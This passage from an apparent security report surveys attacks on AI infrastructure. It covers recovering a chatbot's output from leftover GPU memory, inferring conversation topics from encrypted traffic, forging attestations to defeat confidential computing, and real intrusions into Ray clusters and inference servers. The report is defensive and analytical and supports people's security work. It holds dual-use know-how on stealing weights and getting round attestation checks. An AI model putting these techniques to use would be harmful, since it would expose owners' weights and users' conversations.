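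The attacker reads the data itself rather than a side effect, so this is not strictly a side channel, but the data comes in fragments that the attacker still has to interpret. The researchers tested an AMD gaming card with about 5 MB of local memory, on which a victim was chatting with an open seven-billion-parameter language model. Answering one query left about 181 MB of data for the attacker to collect piece by piece.

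Some of the pieces were weights. There were far too few to rebuild the model, but Sorensen and Khlaaf judged that there were enough to identify which public model it was, and the attacker could then download a complete copy. The last layer of a language model chooses the next word by multiplying the result of the earlier layers by a large table of weights. In this model the table took up 128 MB, but the download included it. The result of the earlier layers took up just 4 KB, small enough to fit in local memory. With both, the attacker could repeat the final multiplication for each word and reproduce the victim's output.

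Several things can break this chain:

- **The model is private.** The attacker cannot download the missing weights, so the 4 KB of numbers cannot easily be turned into words. Sorensen and Khlaaf note that this makes users of open models particularly exposed.
- **The attacker's program runs at the wrong moment.** It has to run just after the last layer. When it was early or late, the recovered text had missing or repeated words.
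- **The attacker picks up the wrong data.** This produced junk words, or words close in meaning to the right one, such as "Facebook" where the real text named a different company.
- **The server answers many people at once.** The experiment had one user. Each group of processing units on this card has 64 KB of local memory, which is room for 16 such results. A server that handled more users together would have to split them up, and the attacker would have to sort out whose numbers were whose.
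- **Nobody else can use the GPU.** Then there is no attacker in a position to read anything.

The researchers also made the test somewhat easier by replacing the chat program's routine for the last multiplication with one that kept the data in a convenient form. They say a more complicated method would work against the original routine, but they did not demonstrate it. The recovered text contained errors but was good enough to follow the conversation.

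The same CVE can let a stranger read a hospital's conversations with an open model on a shared AMD machine, but pose almost no risk to a company that runs a private model on its own GPUs.

Clearing the memory removes the leftover data, but it has to happen in the same uninterrupted operation as the main program. One widely used Linux driver for AMD cards cleared the memory in a separate job after the main program, so an attacker's program could run between the two. Application developers can also add the clearing to their own GPU programs, but these can be hard to find because they are often inside libraries that somebody else wrote. A compiler may also remove the clearing instructions because they appear to do nothing useful.

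### Topics in encrypted traffic

An attacker can also learn about a conversation without going near the machine that runs the model. Chatbots usually send an answer a word or part of a word at a time, so the user can start reading before it is finished. The connection is encrypted, but ordinary encryption hides a message's content but not its length. An internet provider or a café's Wi-Fi operator can therefore record the size and timing of each piece.

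In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timings are enough to reveal a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on versions of the question they had not seen. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models on a measure that rewards finding the right conversations without false alarms, where 100% is perfect. The lowest score was 71%.

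Someone watching a whole network would face a harder task, because almost no one asks about money laundering. Assuming that only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic, the researchers projected that for 17 models an attacker could find a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

That figure is less certain than it looks. The gaps between the reported values imply that each test used about 2,300 unrelated questions, too few to detect a false-alarm rate much lower than one in 2,300. A single false alarm would have changed the projection to about four false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, against an average of 0.2 correct detections, and reduced precision from 100% to about 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively. However, their classifiers kept improving as they collected more data, and a government could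 collect much more than they did.

The attacker also has to choose a topic in advance and train a classifier for it. The method gives only a yes or no answer about that topic and does not recover the text.

Providers can add random padding to each piece of a response, send several pieces together, or insert fake ones. Each defense helped, but none was a complete fix. Sending five pieces at a time reduced the attack's score against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%, although it removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Inserting fake pieces reduced the score for GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic. Padding reduced the score for Microsoft's version of the same model from 97.5% to 92.9%.

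These seemingly small gains matter more when the topic is rare. The attack on Microsoft's GPT-4o scored 90% in the main test, but its projected precision was only about 1% when one in 10,000 conversations was on the topic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added padding, and McDonald and Bar Or think the leak is probably no longer a practical risk, at least against current methods.

### Confidential computing and TEE.fail

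Isolation stops many of the attackers in these experiments, because the membership attack requires sharing a core with the target, and reading leftover data requires access to the GPU that held it. Isolation does not stop someone from watching the network or protect a model's owner from the company that owns the machine.

Confidential computing is meant to deal with that last problem. The processor runs the customer's software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The processor also signs a statement that the protection is on, called an attestation, which the customer can check before sending anything valuable. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs extend the protection to the traffic between processor and GPU. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts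 from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security.

It hides data but not timing. Both of the NC State studies found that their timing differences persisted inside SGX, an older Intel TEE.

A physical attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, targets memory encryption. The attackers place a device between the processor and its memory and record the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack works because server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so an observer can see when a value repeats (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how the researchers built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to their originals, for data with few possible values. The researchers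 again inferred secrets from what they observed, in this case cryptographic keys.

Some of these were keys that sign attestations, and their theft is the most damaging for a model's owner. A dishonest operator who has such a key can produce a valid attestation for a machine with no protection. The owner checks the attestation, finds nothing wrong and sends over the weights. The researchers reported that stolen keys let them defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection in this way and run AI workloads without it. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and a forged attestation passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust.

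The attacker must be able to open the server. Another customer cannot do that, but a data centre employee might, and guarding against such people is one of the main reasons to pay for confidential computing. In a footprint, the claim "the operator cannot read the weights" would need the qualification "unless someone tampers with the memory".

Confidential computing has another gap on the GPU. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, point out that NVIDIA's version restricts access to the GPU's main memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every use would be too slow. An attacker who bypassed the access controls could therefore read the weights. *CLOAKLM* also puts the slowdown from confidential computing at 10% to 20%, which is one reason most models run without it.

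### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a system designed to make a stolen copy of GPU memory harder to use. Common AI software stores a model's weights in long, continuous stretches and in a predictable order, which a thief who has only the raw bytes can use to reconstruct the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters each one across memory in separate 2 MB pages, and periodically moves the pages. The software tracks where the weights are so the model can still use them. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying memory over it.

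To test this, the researchers copied GPU memory with a previously published technique and tried to reassemble the models. They gave the attacker the model's architecture and one correct answer to check against. They rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours without scrambling, but could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in the same time with it. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, too many to try. The scrambling took 1.5 to 3 seconds and had no measurable effect on the speed of answers.

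However, the attack the researchers tested was designed for unscrambled memory. A thief who knows about CloakLM would not have to try every order if a page's contents reveal where it belongs. For example, if a company adapted a public model, as many do, a thief could look for the closest match to each stolen page in the public version. The experiments do not show how well the scrambling would resist this. The researchers also had no hardware for tapping the link between processor and GPU, so they simulated that attack in software.

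CloakLM assumes that the machine serving the model is trustworthy. An intruder who takes over that machine can read the map, so CloakLM would not have stopped the host takeovers in the Rowhammer experiments. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

### Why hardware leaks last

Most of these leaks come from features that make chips faster or cheaper to run, such as shutting down the matrix unit to save power or skipping zeros to save time. Intel once sold a TEE for personal computers that resisted attacks like TEE.fail because its encryption changed with every write, but dropped it partly because it was slow. To remove a leak, the maker has to give up some of the speed or savings, usually for all customers, including those with no secrets to protect.

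A new design also takes years to reach the machines in use. The NC State group was in contact with Intel about GATEBLEED from May 2023 to May 2024, and Intel confirmed the findings. In June 2024, the server maker Lenovo released a firmware update that mitigates the most serious variants but not all. LeftoverLocals was simpler to fix but still took a long time, because each manufacturer had to act separately. By February 2024, NVIDIA and Arm had confirmed that their GPUs were not affected, and Qualcomm had a patch for some devices. Apple had fixed its newest chips, but the M2 MacBook Air remained vulnerable, and AMD was still considering how to respond.

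TEE.fail may have no fix on current processors. Changing the memory encryption would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for such a change unrealistic as of 2026. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their products promise to prevent. TEE.fail, like GPUThor, has no CVE number.

### From the laboratory to a shared cluster

In the GATEBLEED and LeftoverLocals experiments, the researchers placed the attacker on the same machine as the victim. A real attacker has to find out which machine runs the model, rent space on it and, for GATEBLEED, land on the same core. None of the studies measured how often this would succeed at a cloud provider. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought cloud companies were unlikely to let customers share a GPU in the way their attack needs, but they could not find enough public information to be sure.

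Production systems also differ from the test models. Jain and colleagues note that large language models usually run alone on a machine because they need so much memory. Most run on GPUs, where a leak in a CPU's matrix unit would not expose them. The more likely victims are smaller models, such as fraud detectors or medical image classifiers, that share a server with other work.

Noise may be less of an obstacle than expected. Kalyanapu and colleagues sent a signal based on the matrix unit's wake-up delay across a busy working network at about one bit every 15 seconds, where an older method failed. But that test moved secret bits out of a prepared program and did not involve membership inference, for which they reported accuracy only with the attacker on the same core.

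Whisper Leak is the exception because McDonald and Bar Or tested real commercial services, but they recorded single questions from their own machines. Real conversations have many turns, which might help the attacker, and real networks carry other traffic at the same time, which might make the attack harder.

Unlike outside researchers, a cluster's operator knows which customers share cores and GPUs, whether the servers batch requests, and which models are public. The operator can also run the published test code for GATEBLEED and LeftoverLocals on its own machines to check whether the first step of each attack works there.

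## What studies of vulnerability records show

In the hardware experiments, researchers spent months finding out what one fault could do to a model. A security team usually has only a short public record of a flaw and must decide quickly how urgent it is. Since 2025, several groups have studied such records in bulk. Their results show how far a defender can trace the route from a flaw to an AI asset using the record alone.

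### Familiar mistakes in AI software

GitHub, a site where developers share code, publishes security advisories that list the affected package, the type of weakness, its severity and the fixed versions. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned large language models (LLMs) or related tools. They found no new type of programming mistake specific to language models. The most common weakness was code injection (CWE-94), in which a program runs text that an attacker supplied, with 24 cases. Command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), the weakness behind the first DALI flaw, had 22 cases each. Ordinary code scanners and patches work against all of these, although about a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

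GitHub's advisories have no field showing whether AI is involved, so the researchers read the documentation of all 133 affected packages. They found that 84 packages existed to run or coordinate language models and 16 were general tools that AI systems often use, such as databases. The other 33 had little to do with AI, but their 35 advisories had matched the search. A security team that searched by keyword would have to remove these advisories. It would also miss any flaw whose record doesn't mention AI, such as the DALI flaws.

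Two of the researchers then labelled 100 advisories by hand, using OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications. They chose "supply chain" for 44 advisories, "excessive agency" (a model with more freedom or permissions than it should have) for 20 and "prompt injection" for 18. Only seven involved poisoned data or models. They needed more than one label for 37 advisories. Seven advisories combined prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive agency. In such a case, an attacker's text influences what the model passes to another program, which acts on it without any check.

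One advisory concerns spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-analysis software. It correctly classifies the flaw as CWE-94, because an attacker can get the library to run code. According to Shifat and colleagues, the CWE label does not show that the attack works through prompt templates and model-generated text. An engineer who saw only the label would check who can submit code to the program, but might not think to check who can influence the model's prompts.

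The OWASP labels add some of the missing context, but they do not identify the asset either. For example, "supply chain" means that the flaw came with a third-party component, so an analyst still has to find out whether an attacker could read the weights, add training examples or only crash the server.

### When the model has to take part

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), Ma, Rong and colleagues studied which attacks work only if a language model does something. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five security researchers traced how each attack would work. They judged that 116 of the flaws were related to language models and that 41 of these could be exploited only if the model took part.

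In 20 of the 41 flaws, the model writes code or an expression and the surrounding program runs it. In seven it writes a database query, and in another seven it chooses a tool or the tool's inputs. The remaining seven arise when a program displays or interprets the model's output. Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 (51.2%) were rated critical, a larger share than in the other collections they compared. With so few flaws, the exact percentage means little, and a platform that pays for serious flaws may attract more of them.

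A defender should not use this distinction to decide which flaws matter to AI. Ma and colleagues mention a flaw in Transformers, a widely used model library, that lets a malicious model file run code when somebody loads it. They classify it as conventional because exploiting it doesn't require the model to produce an answer. In asset-level analysis it would be one of the more worrying flaws, since the attacker's code runs in the program that loads the weights. A team that kept only the 41 flaws would discard this one and many others like it.

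Flaws that pass through a model also seem harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of a repair agent and a language model. On average, these fixed 25.8% of the 41 flaws of this kind, 10.8 percentage points below their success rate on the other 75 LLM-related flaws. The developers' own fixes were also larger, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the other flaws. The agents' failed patches usually either left the flaw open or closed it by breaking a legitimate function.

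A flaw in the LlamaIndex library shows why. The library used a model to write database queries, and an attacker could get the model to write a query that created files. The repair agent blocked queries containing certain words, including harmless queries that used the word "attach". The developers instead made the database refuse the dangerous operation, no matter how the model phrased the request. The gap in repair rates may not last, because the best combination in the study fixed 22 of the 41 flaws (54%) and 42 of the 75 (56%). Also, none of the four models in the study is among today's strongest.

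### The same flaw in several projects

A vulnerability record names the product in which somebody found a flaw, but other products may have the same flaw. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 688 open-source projects for training, running and connecting models. Many of these projects do the same jobs with separately written code. The study found several recurring patterns among 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 18 projects. The last column below interprets the four strongest patterns in terms of AI assets, and this interpretation was not part of the study.

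| Recurring flaw | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Likely effect on AI assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests exhaust a server that runs a model | 16 | 4 | Blocks the model's outputs |
| Users get around access controls | 13 | 4 | Depends on what the controls protect |
| A server fetches an address that the attacker chose | 11 | 7 | May expose data on internal systems |
| Loading a model file runs code hidden in it | 9 | 5 | Exposes whatever the loading program can read or change, usually including weights |

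The researchers then built InfraScope, a system of AI agents that takes a known flaw and looks for equivalents in other projects. They gave it eight known flaws and 20 projects to search. It reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. One of the known flaws could let an attacker's code run when LLaMA-Factory, a tool for further training existing models, loaded an adapter (a small set of extra weights). InfraScope found a similar flaw in ms-swift, another training tool. The two programs passed the adapter file along in different ways, so a search for copied code could have missed the flaw in ms-swift.

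Across this test and a separate case study, InfraScope found more than 20 previously unknown flaws. By the time of the paper, developers had acknowledged 11, and four had CVE numbers. When the LLaMA-Factory flaw became public, a company that used ms-swift would have found no record under that name. Companies therefore have reason to check each new record for whether any of their own programs do the same job as the affected one.

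### From a flaw to an attacker's technique

Even for ordinary attacks, it is hard to tell from a vulnerability record what an attacker would do. MITRE publishes tables that seem to offer a way to do this. One set links each type of weakness in CWE to entries in CAPEC, a catalogue of common attack patterns, and another links CAPEC to techniques in ATT&CK. A program can follow these links for any CVE that has a CWE label.

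In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of CIRCL, a Luxembourg centre that responds to security incidents, measured the results of this automatic mapping using an existing database covering 39,156 CVEs from 2024. The links gave at least one technique to 88.3% of the CVEs. The median labelled CVE received eight, and nearly a fifth of all the CVEs received 20 or more. One technique, which tricks a computer into running the wrong program by interfering with the list of folders it searches, appeared on 53% of the labelled CVEs. Few people would expect half of all flaws to involve it.

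The tables assign the same techniques to every flaw with the same CWE label. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy give the example of a cross-site scripting flaw, in which an attacker puts a script into a web page that other people visit. The tables connected its label to 48 attack patterns, and through them to techniques for disguising files and hijacking programs, which have nothing to do with the flaw.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had better results with expert labels. MITRE's analysts had mapped 1,207 CVEs to attack techniques by hand, recording how an attacker would exploit each flaw, what would happen immediately and what that might lead to. The researchers trained a small language-model classifier on most of these CVEs and tested it on the rest. On average, its top five suggestions included about 67% of the techniques the experts had chosen. A simpler method, which compares the wording of a CVE with that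 of each technique, scored 32%.

That 67% slightly overstates the classifier's performance, because the test counted only the 57 techniques the classifier can suggest. The others had too few examples for it to learn from. For one flaw in the test set, experts had listed 12 techniques, and only six were among those 57. The classifier also performed much worse on rare techniques than on common ones.

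Expert labelling is slow, so the researchers tried using a large open language model to label more CVEs. About 43% of the techniques it chose matched the experts' choices, and it found 36% of the techniques the experts had listed. This gives an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Adding 984 CVEs labelled this way did not help the classifier. The share of expert techniques in its top five went from 67.3% to 65.1%, a drop that could be due to chance, and it got measurably worse on rare techniques. By contrast, adding the last 250 or so expert-labelled CVEs had raised the share by 1.7 points.

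An early trial with one training run suggested that the extra labels did harm, and a second with five runs suggested that they helped. Both results were misleading because the researchers had chosen the best version of each classifier using the same small test set they used to report its score. They corrected this and repeated the comparison. Their result covers one family of open models, and they acknowledge that a stronger commercial model might do better. Experts also disagree about these mappings to a similar degree, so better models may not remove all the difficulty.

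### The further step to AI attacks

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy did not study attacks on AI, but their work suggests that a table linking CWE labels to AI attacks would probably fail in the same way as the existing tables. For the first DALI flaw, the table would have to link CWE-502 to every AI attack that code execution could support, whether or not a company trains models with DALI.

A classifier that reads the text of the record would also lack information about how each company uses the library, and more training examples would not supply it. Errors would also build up if a second classifier went from techniques to AI attacks. If each classifier recovered 67% of the right answers and their mistakes were independent, the pair would recover only about 45%.

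There is also reason to expect asset-level analysis to do better. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used a catalogue of 697 techniques and sub-techniques, while the Intel method has only eight asset types and nine capabilities. A capability, such as being able to change data rather than only read it, is also closer to what a vulnerability description usually contains. MITRE's analysts already record the immediate effect of exploiting a flaw, which resembles a capability. Experts might agree more often on such labels, but this would need measuring.

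Until then, automatic mappings are most useful as suggestions. CIRCL's public vulnerability site shows the classifier's output with a warning that no analyst has checked it.

### What a severity score measures

Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, explains that a CVSS base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the two parts are:

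impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 for high harm, 0.22 for low harm and 0 for none. The four factors in the second line are larger when the attack is easier. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

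Because confidentiality, integrity and availability have equal weight, very different flaws can get the same score. If any ordinary user of a machine can attack a model-training program running there, exploitability is 1.83, and high harm to one of the three properties adds 3.60, whichever property it is.

| What the flaw allows | Score | What it could mean for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything in the program's memory | 5.5 | Theft of the weights and training data |
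| Changing everything in the program's memory | 5.5 | Poisoned training data or altered weights |
| Stopping the program | 5.5 | A delayed training run |

A flaw with a low score can also give an attacker a serious capability. Suppose a flaw lets any logged-in user add examples to a training set over a network, but not read or change existing ones. A scorer could reasonably rate the harm to integrity as low, which gives a score of 4.3. But an attacker needs no other access to the training data to plant a backdoor.

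Customers can adjust CVSS scores to their own circumstances. If the company in the first example marks confidentiality as highly important for its training program, the score for the flaw that allows reading rises to 7.3, and the other two stay at 5.5. But the company can make this adjustment only if it already knows that the program holds valuable weights and that an attacker could reach them.

Scorers also disagree about the same vulnerability. In one case in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), GitHub rated an attack as complex and NIST rated it as simple. They agreed on the other seven values, but the CVSS formula gives a score of 6.5 (medium) for GitHub's ratings and 8.2 (high) for NIST's.

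CVSS fits attacks on the model itself even less well. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other schemes to 56 attacks on language models, from prompt injection to backdoors. The scores varied little between attacks, and the researchers concluded that many of the schemes' criteria were unsuitable. But they had three language models do the scoring and averaged and rounded the results, which would have removed some of the differences between attacks.

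### Proposals for better scores

FIRST, the international association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS, published version 4.0 in 2023. This version scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. A scorer can therefore record that a flaw in a data loader harms a downstream system, but can rate that harm only as high, low or none for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

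OWASP has gone further with AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) introduced the current draft in March. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with a score for the agent's own risks, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing protections. In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, Huang describes the added criteria, which include how independently an agent acts and whether someone could manipulate its goals. The same library flaw could then score higher in an agent that can run commands than in a chatbot that can only answer questions.

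This should help with the flaws that Ma and colleagues studied, in which a model's output causes the damage. It helps little with a flaw in a driver that an image classifier relies on. The classifier has no goals to manipulate and takes no actions, but the flaw may still expose its weights.

The CVE Program recommends a more modest change that might help more with conventional flaws, which is to include in each record the configurations, access and other conditions an attack depends on. It also recommends adding an analysis under SSVC, a scheme that covers questions such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. With the conditions in the record, an analyst could rule out many flaws without contacting the vendor, but would still have to find out which AI assets the affected program handles.

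### Triage at 100,000 records a year

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to the security company VulnCheck. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 that afternoon. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Gamblin and Leverett (2026), in *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update*, raised FIRST's forecast for the year to about 66,000 in June, but the total passed that figure in September.

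VulnCheck's count averages about 316 new records a day. Most concern software that a given company does not use, but a large company might still have to consider 1,000 in a year. Assessing each one against the eight asset types would take 8,000 judgements.

Data on exploitation can shorten the list. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, and Cornelißen reports that this share has stayed steady as the total has grown. At that rate, attackers would be known to exploit 14 of the company's 1,000 flaws, and assessing those would take 112 judgements. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends combining exploitation data with how exposed an asset is and what its loss would cost the business. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, puts the exploited share of flaws found with AI at about 1% in July.

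The 1.4% needs care because the number of published flaws can grow for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. A flaw also counts as exploited only after someone notices an attack and a catalogue lists it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks on eight flaws in medical-records software. None of the eight was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, which many companies rely on.

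Evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw is a good reason to deal with it quickly. A lack of such evidence is a weaker reason to delay dealing with a flaw that gives access to weights or training data, because victims are less likely to notice these attacks than ransomware.

### Flaws without a record

Databases contain only vulnerabilities that people have found and disclosed, which can take years. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the packages that 52 open language models depend on and collected 890 vulnerabilities. Half had existed for more than 56.2 months, nearly five years, before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Before a vulnerability was disclosed, an analyst working from records would have had no reason to include it in a footprint.

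Disclosure does not always lead to a repair either. Of the models that listed their packages in a configuration file, 75.8% listed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. The share that an attacker could have exploited may be lower, because some models may never have used the faulty part of the package. Only 17.3% of the 52 projects had accepted any code changes that dealt with vulnerabilities.

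The studies also cover only part of the software that AI companies use. Shifat, Ma, Dong, Liu and their colleagues all examined open-source projects, where outsiders can read the code and report flaws. A company's private training pipeline may have just as many flaws, but those flaws rarely receive CVE numbers because no one outside the company has to install the fix. Operators' mistakes, such as leaving an inference server open to the internet, do not normally get CVE numbers either.

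Most hardware leaks are also missing from CVE records. A company that built its footprint from those records alone could list hundreds of software flaws and still omit both GPUThor and TEE.fail.

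## Software flaws found and exploited in deployed AI infrastructure

A vulnerability record describes what an attacker might do with a flaw. People who find flaws in AI infrastructure or clean up after intrusions can sometimes report what somebody actually did. Their reports mix three levels of evidence. A flaw may put an AI asset within an attacker's reach, a researcher may use the flaw to reach the asset, or an attacker may use the flaw for an AI-specific attack such as poisoning. Cases from 2023 to late 2026 contain plenty of evidence that attackers could have reached weights and training data. Intruders did reach AI assets in two of these cases, but none of the reports confirms an AI-specific attack.

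### A Ray flaw that its maker disputes

Ray spreads AI work over many computers, and the developers of Step 3.5 Flash used it to prepare training text. People submit work to Ray as jobs, and a job can be any program. The job interface does not check who is submitting, so anyone who can reach it over a network can run code on the cluster. That person can then usually read and change whatever the cluster handles, including training data, weights and users' requests.

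The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and still had no patch in November 2025. Researchers reported it with four others in late 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed the other four but disputed this one. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* gives the company's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a "strictly controlled network environment". Anyscale has a point, since Ray is designed to run submitted code. But according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Ray's deployment guide encouraged users to expose the dashboard that contains the interface, and many ready-made configurations could put the dashboard on the internet by default.

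The dispute also made the flaw harder to notice. Many scanners ignore CVEs with a "disputed" tag, and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities initially left this one out. So a security team could have scanned a Ray cluster and received no warning, despite the flaw's severity score of 9.8.

By March 2024 Oligo Security had found hundreds of clusters that intruders had entered, some at least seven months earlier. Most contained cryptocurrency-mining programs or gave the intruders continuing remote access. Job histories showed intruders copying password hashes. Oligo writes that an attacker could have stolen models or infected them during training, but it reports no case of either.

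The credentials that the researchers found on these machines included access tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The tokens are not AI assets themselves, but a thief could have used them to make any change to a company's published models, including replacing them. Anyone who then downloaded those models would have received the altered versions.

The attacks grew after the disclosure. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a campaign in which intruders mined cryptocurrency on Ray clusters, took database passwords and launched denial-of-service attacks on websites. To avoid attention, they used only about 60% of the processing power and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. One cluster would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. The researchers counted over 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few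 thousand in the first investigation. Some were decoys, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already under an intruder's control. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, reported in January that established botnets had also begun to use the flaw.

One server in the second campaign had access to a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say it would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because the files would have to shrink more than 4,000-fold. Even at 240 GB, the archive was probably worth more to the company than the computing time. The intruders could have taken it, but the researchers do not show that they did. Mining may have been easier to profit from, because anyone can turn GPU time into money within hours, while selling a stolen classifier requires finding a buyer.

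### Escaping from a container on a shared GPU machine

A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. Cloud companies may run several customers' AI software in containers on one GPU machine, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects those containers to the GPU. The security company Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that could let a malicious container break out and gain root access to the host machine. The flaw is rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July 2025, about two months after Wiz reported it.

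Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a test in which researchers escaped from a container and ran a harmless command as root. From that position, an attacker could read or change the models and data of every customer on the machine. The researchers did not go that far with this flaw, but a few months earlier they had used similar flaws to reach sensitive customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

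According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation on 18 July 2025. That was three days after the fix came out, so the entry is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

How an attacker could exploit the flaw depends on who can start a container. At a cloud service that runs customers' containers, any customer might be able to read and change other customers' weights. At a company that runs only its own containers, an attacker would first have to tamper with one of them or persuade a developer to run a malicious one. Both kinds of operator should update the toolkit to version 1.17.8 or later. Wiz also recommends adding a stronger barrier between customers, such as virtual machines, rather than relying on containers alone.

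### Scores for single flaws and for whole chains

Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, runs models from most major frameworks. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports a chain of three flaws that starts with a minor information leak. The leak exposes an internal detail of the server, which an attacker can use to read and change part of the server's private memory. The researchers say this could let someone without an account take over the whole server.

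None of the three flaws has a score in the critical range, which starts at 9.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) gives the initial leak 7.5 and lists information disclosure as the only possible result. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) gives another flaw in the chain 8.1 and mentions code execution and data tampering. The third, CVE-2025-23334, scores 5.9 according to BeyondMachines. An analyst who read only the record of the leak would have no reason to think it could help someone change a model's answers.

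Wiz lists model theft and manipulated answers among the possible consequences, but does not report doing either. It publicly describes several ways to get from access to the server's memory to full control, but withholds the details. NVIDIA fixed the chain of flaws in Triton version 25.07. Operators who do not serve models written in Python also need the update, because the flaws are in a Python component that other parts of Triton sometimes use.

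A similar chain in vLLM, a popular inference engine for language models, got a very different score. MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) gives CVE-2026-22778 a 9.8. The flaw itself is an error message that reveals where some of the program's data sits in memory, which leaves an attacker about eight possible locations to guess from instead of about four billion. An attacker who combines this leak with a second flaw, in software that vLLM uses to decode video, can run code on the server.

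The 9.8 therefore covers the whole attack chain, while Triton's scores each cover a single flaw. A company that ranked the two leaks by score would put vLLM's far above Triton's, although either can be the first step in a server takeover. The weakness labels could instead lead the company to underrate vLLM's flaw. The vLLM record lists it under CWE-532, sensitive information in a log file, and Red Hat, which sells products containing vLLM, lists it under CWE-209, sensitive information in an error message. A team that searched its records for code-execution weaknesses would not find the flaw under either label.

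Someone who took over a vLLM server could probably copy the model's weights, read users' prompts and change the answers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) limits the flaw to servers that run a video model on versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. On those servers, the attacker needs no account, and requiring an access key does not stop the attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical for this reason. CISA listed no exploitation on the day after publication, but that is again too early to mean much.

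### One mistake in six inference systems

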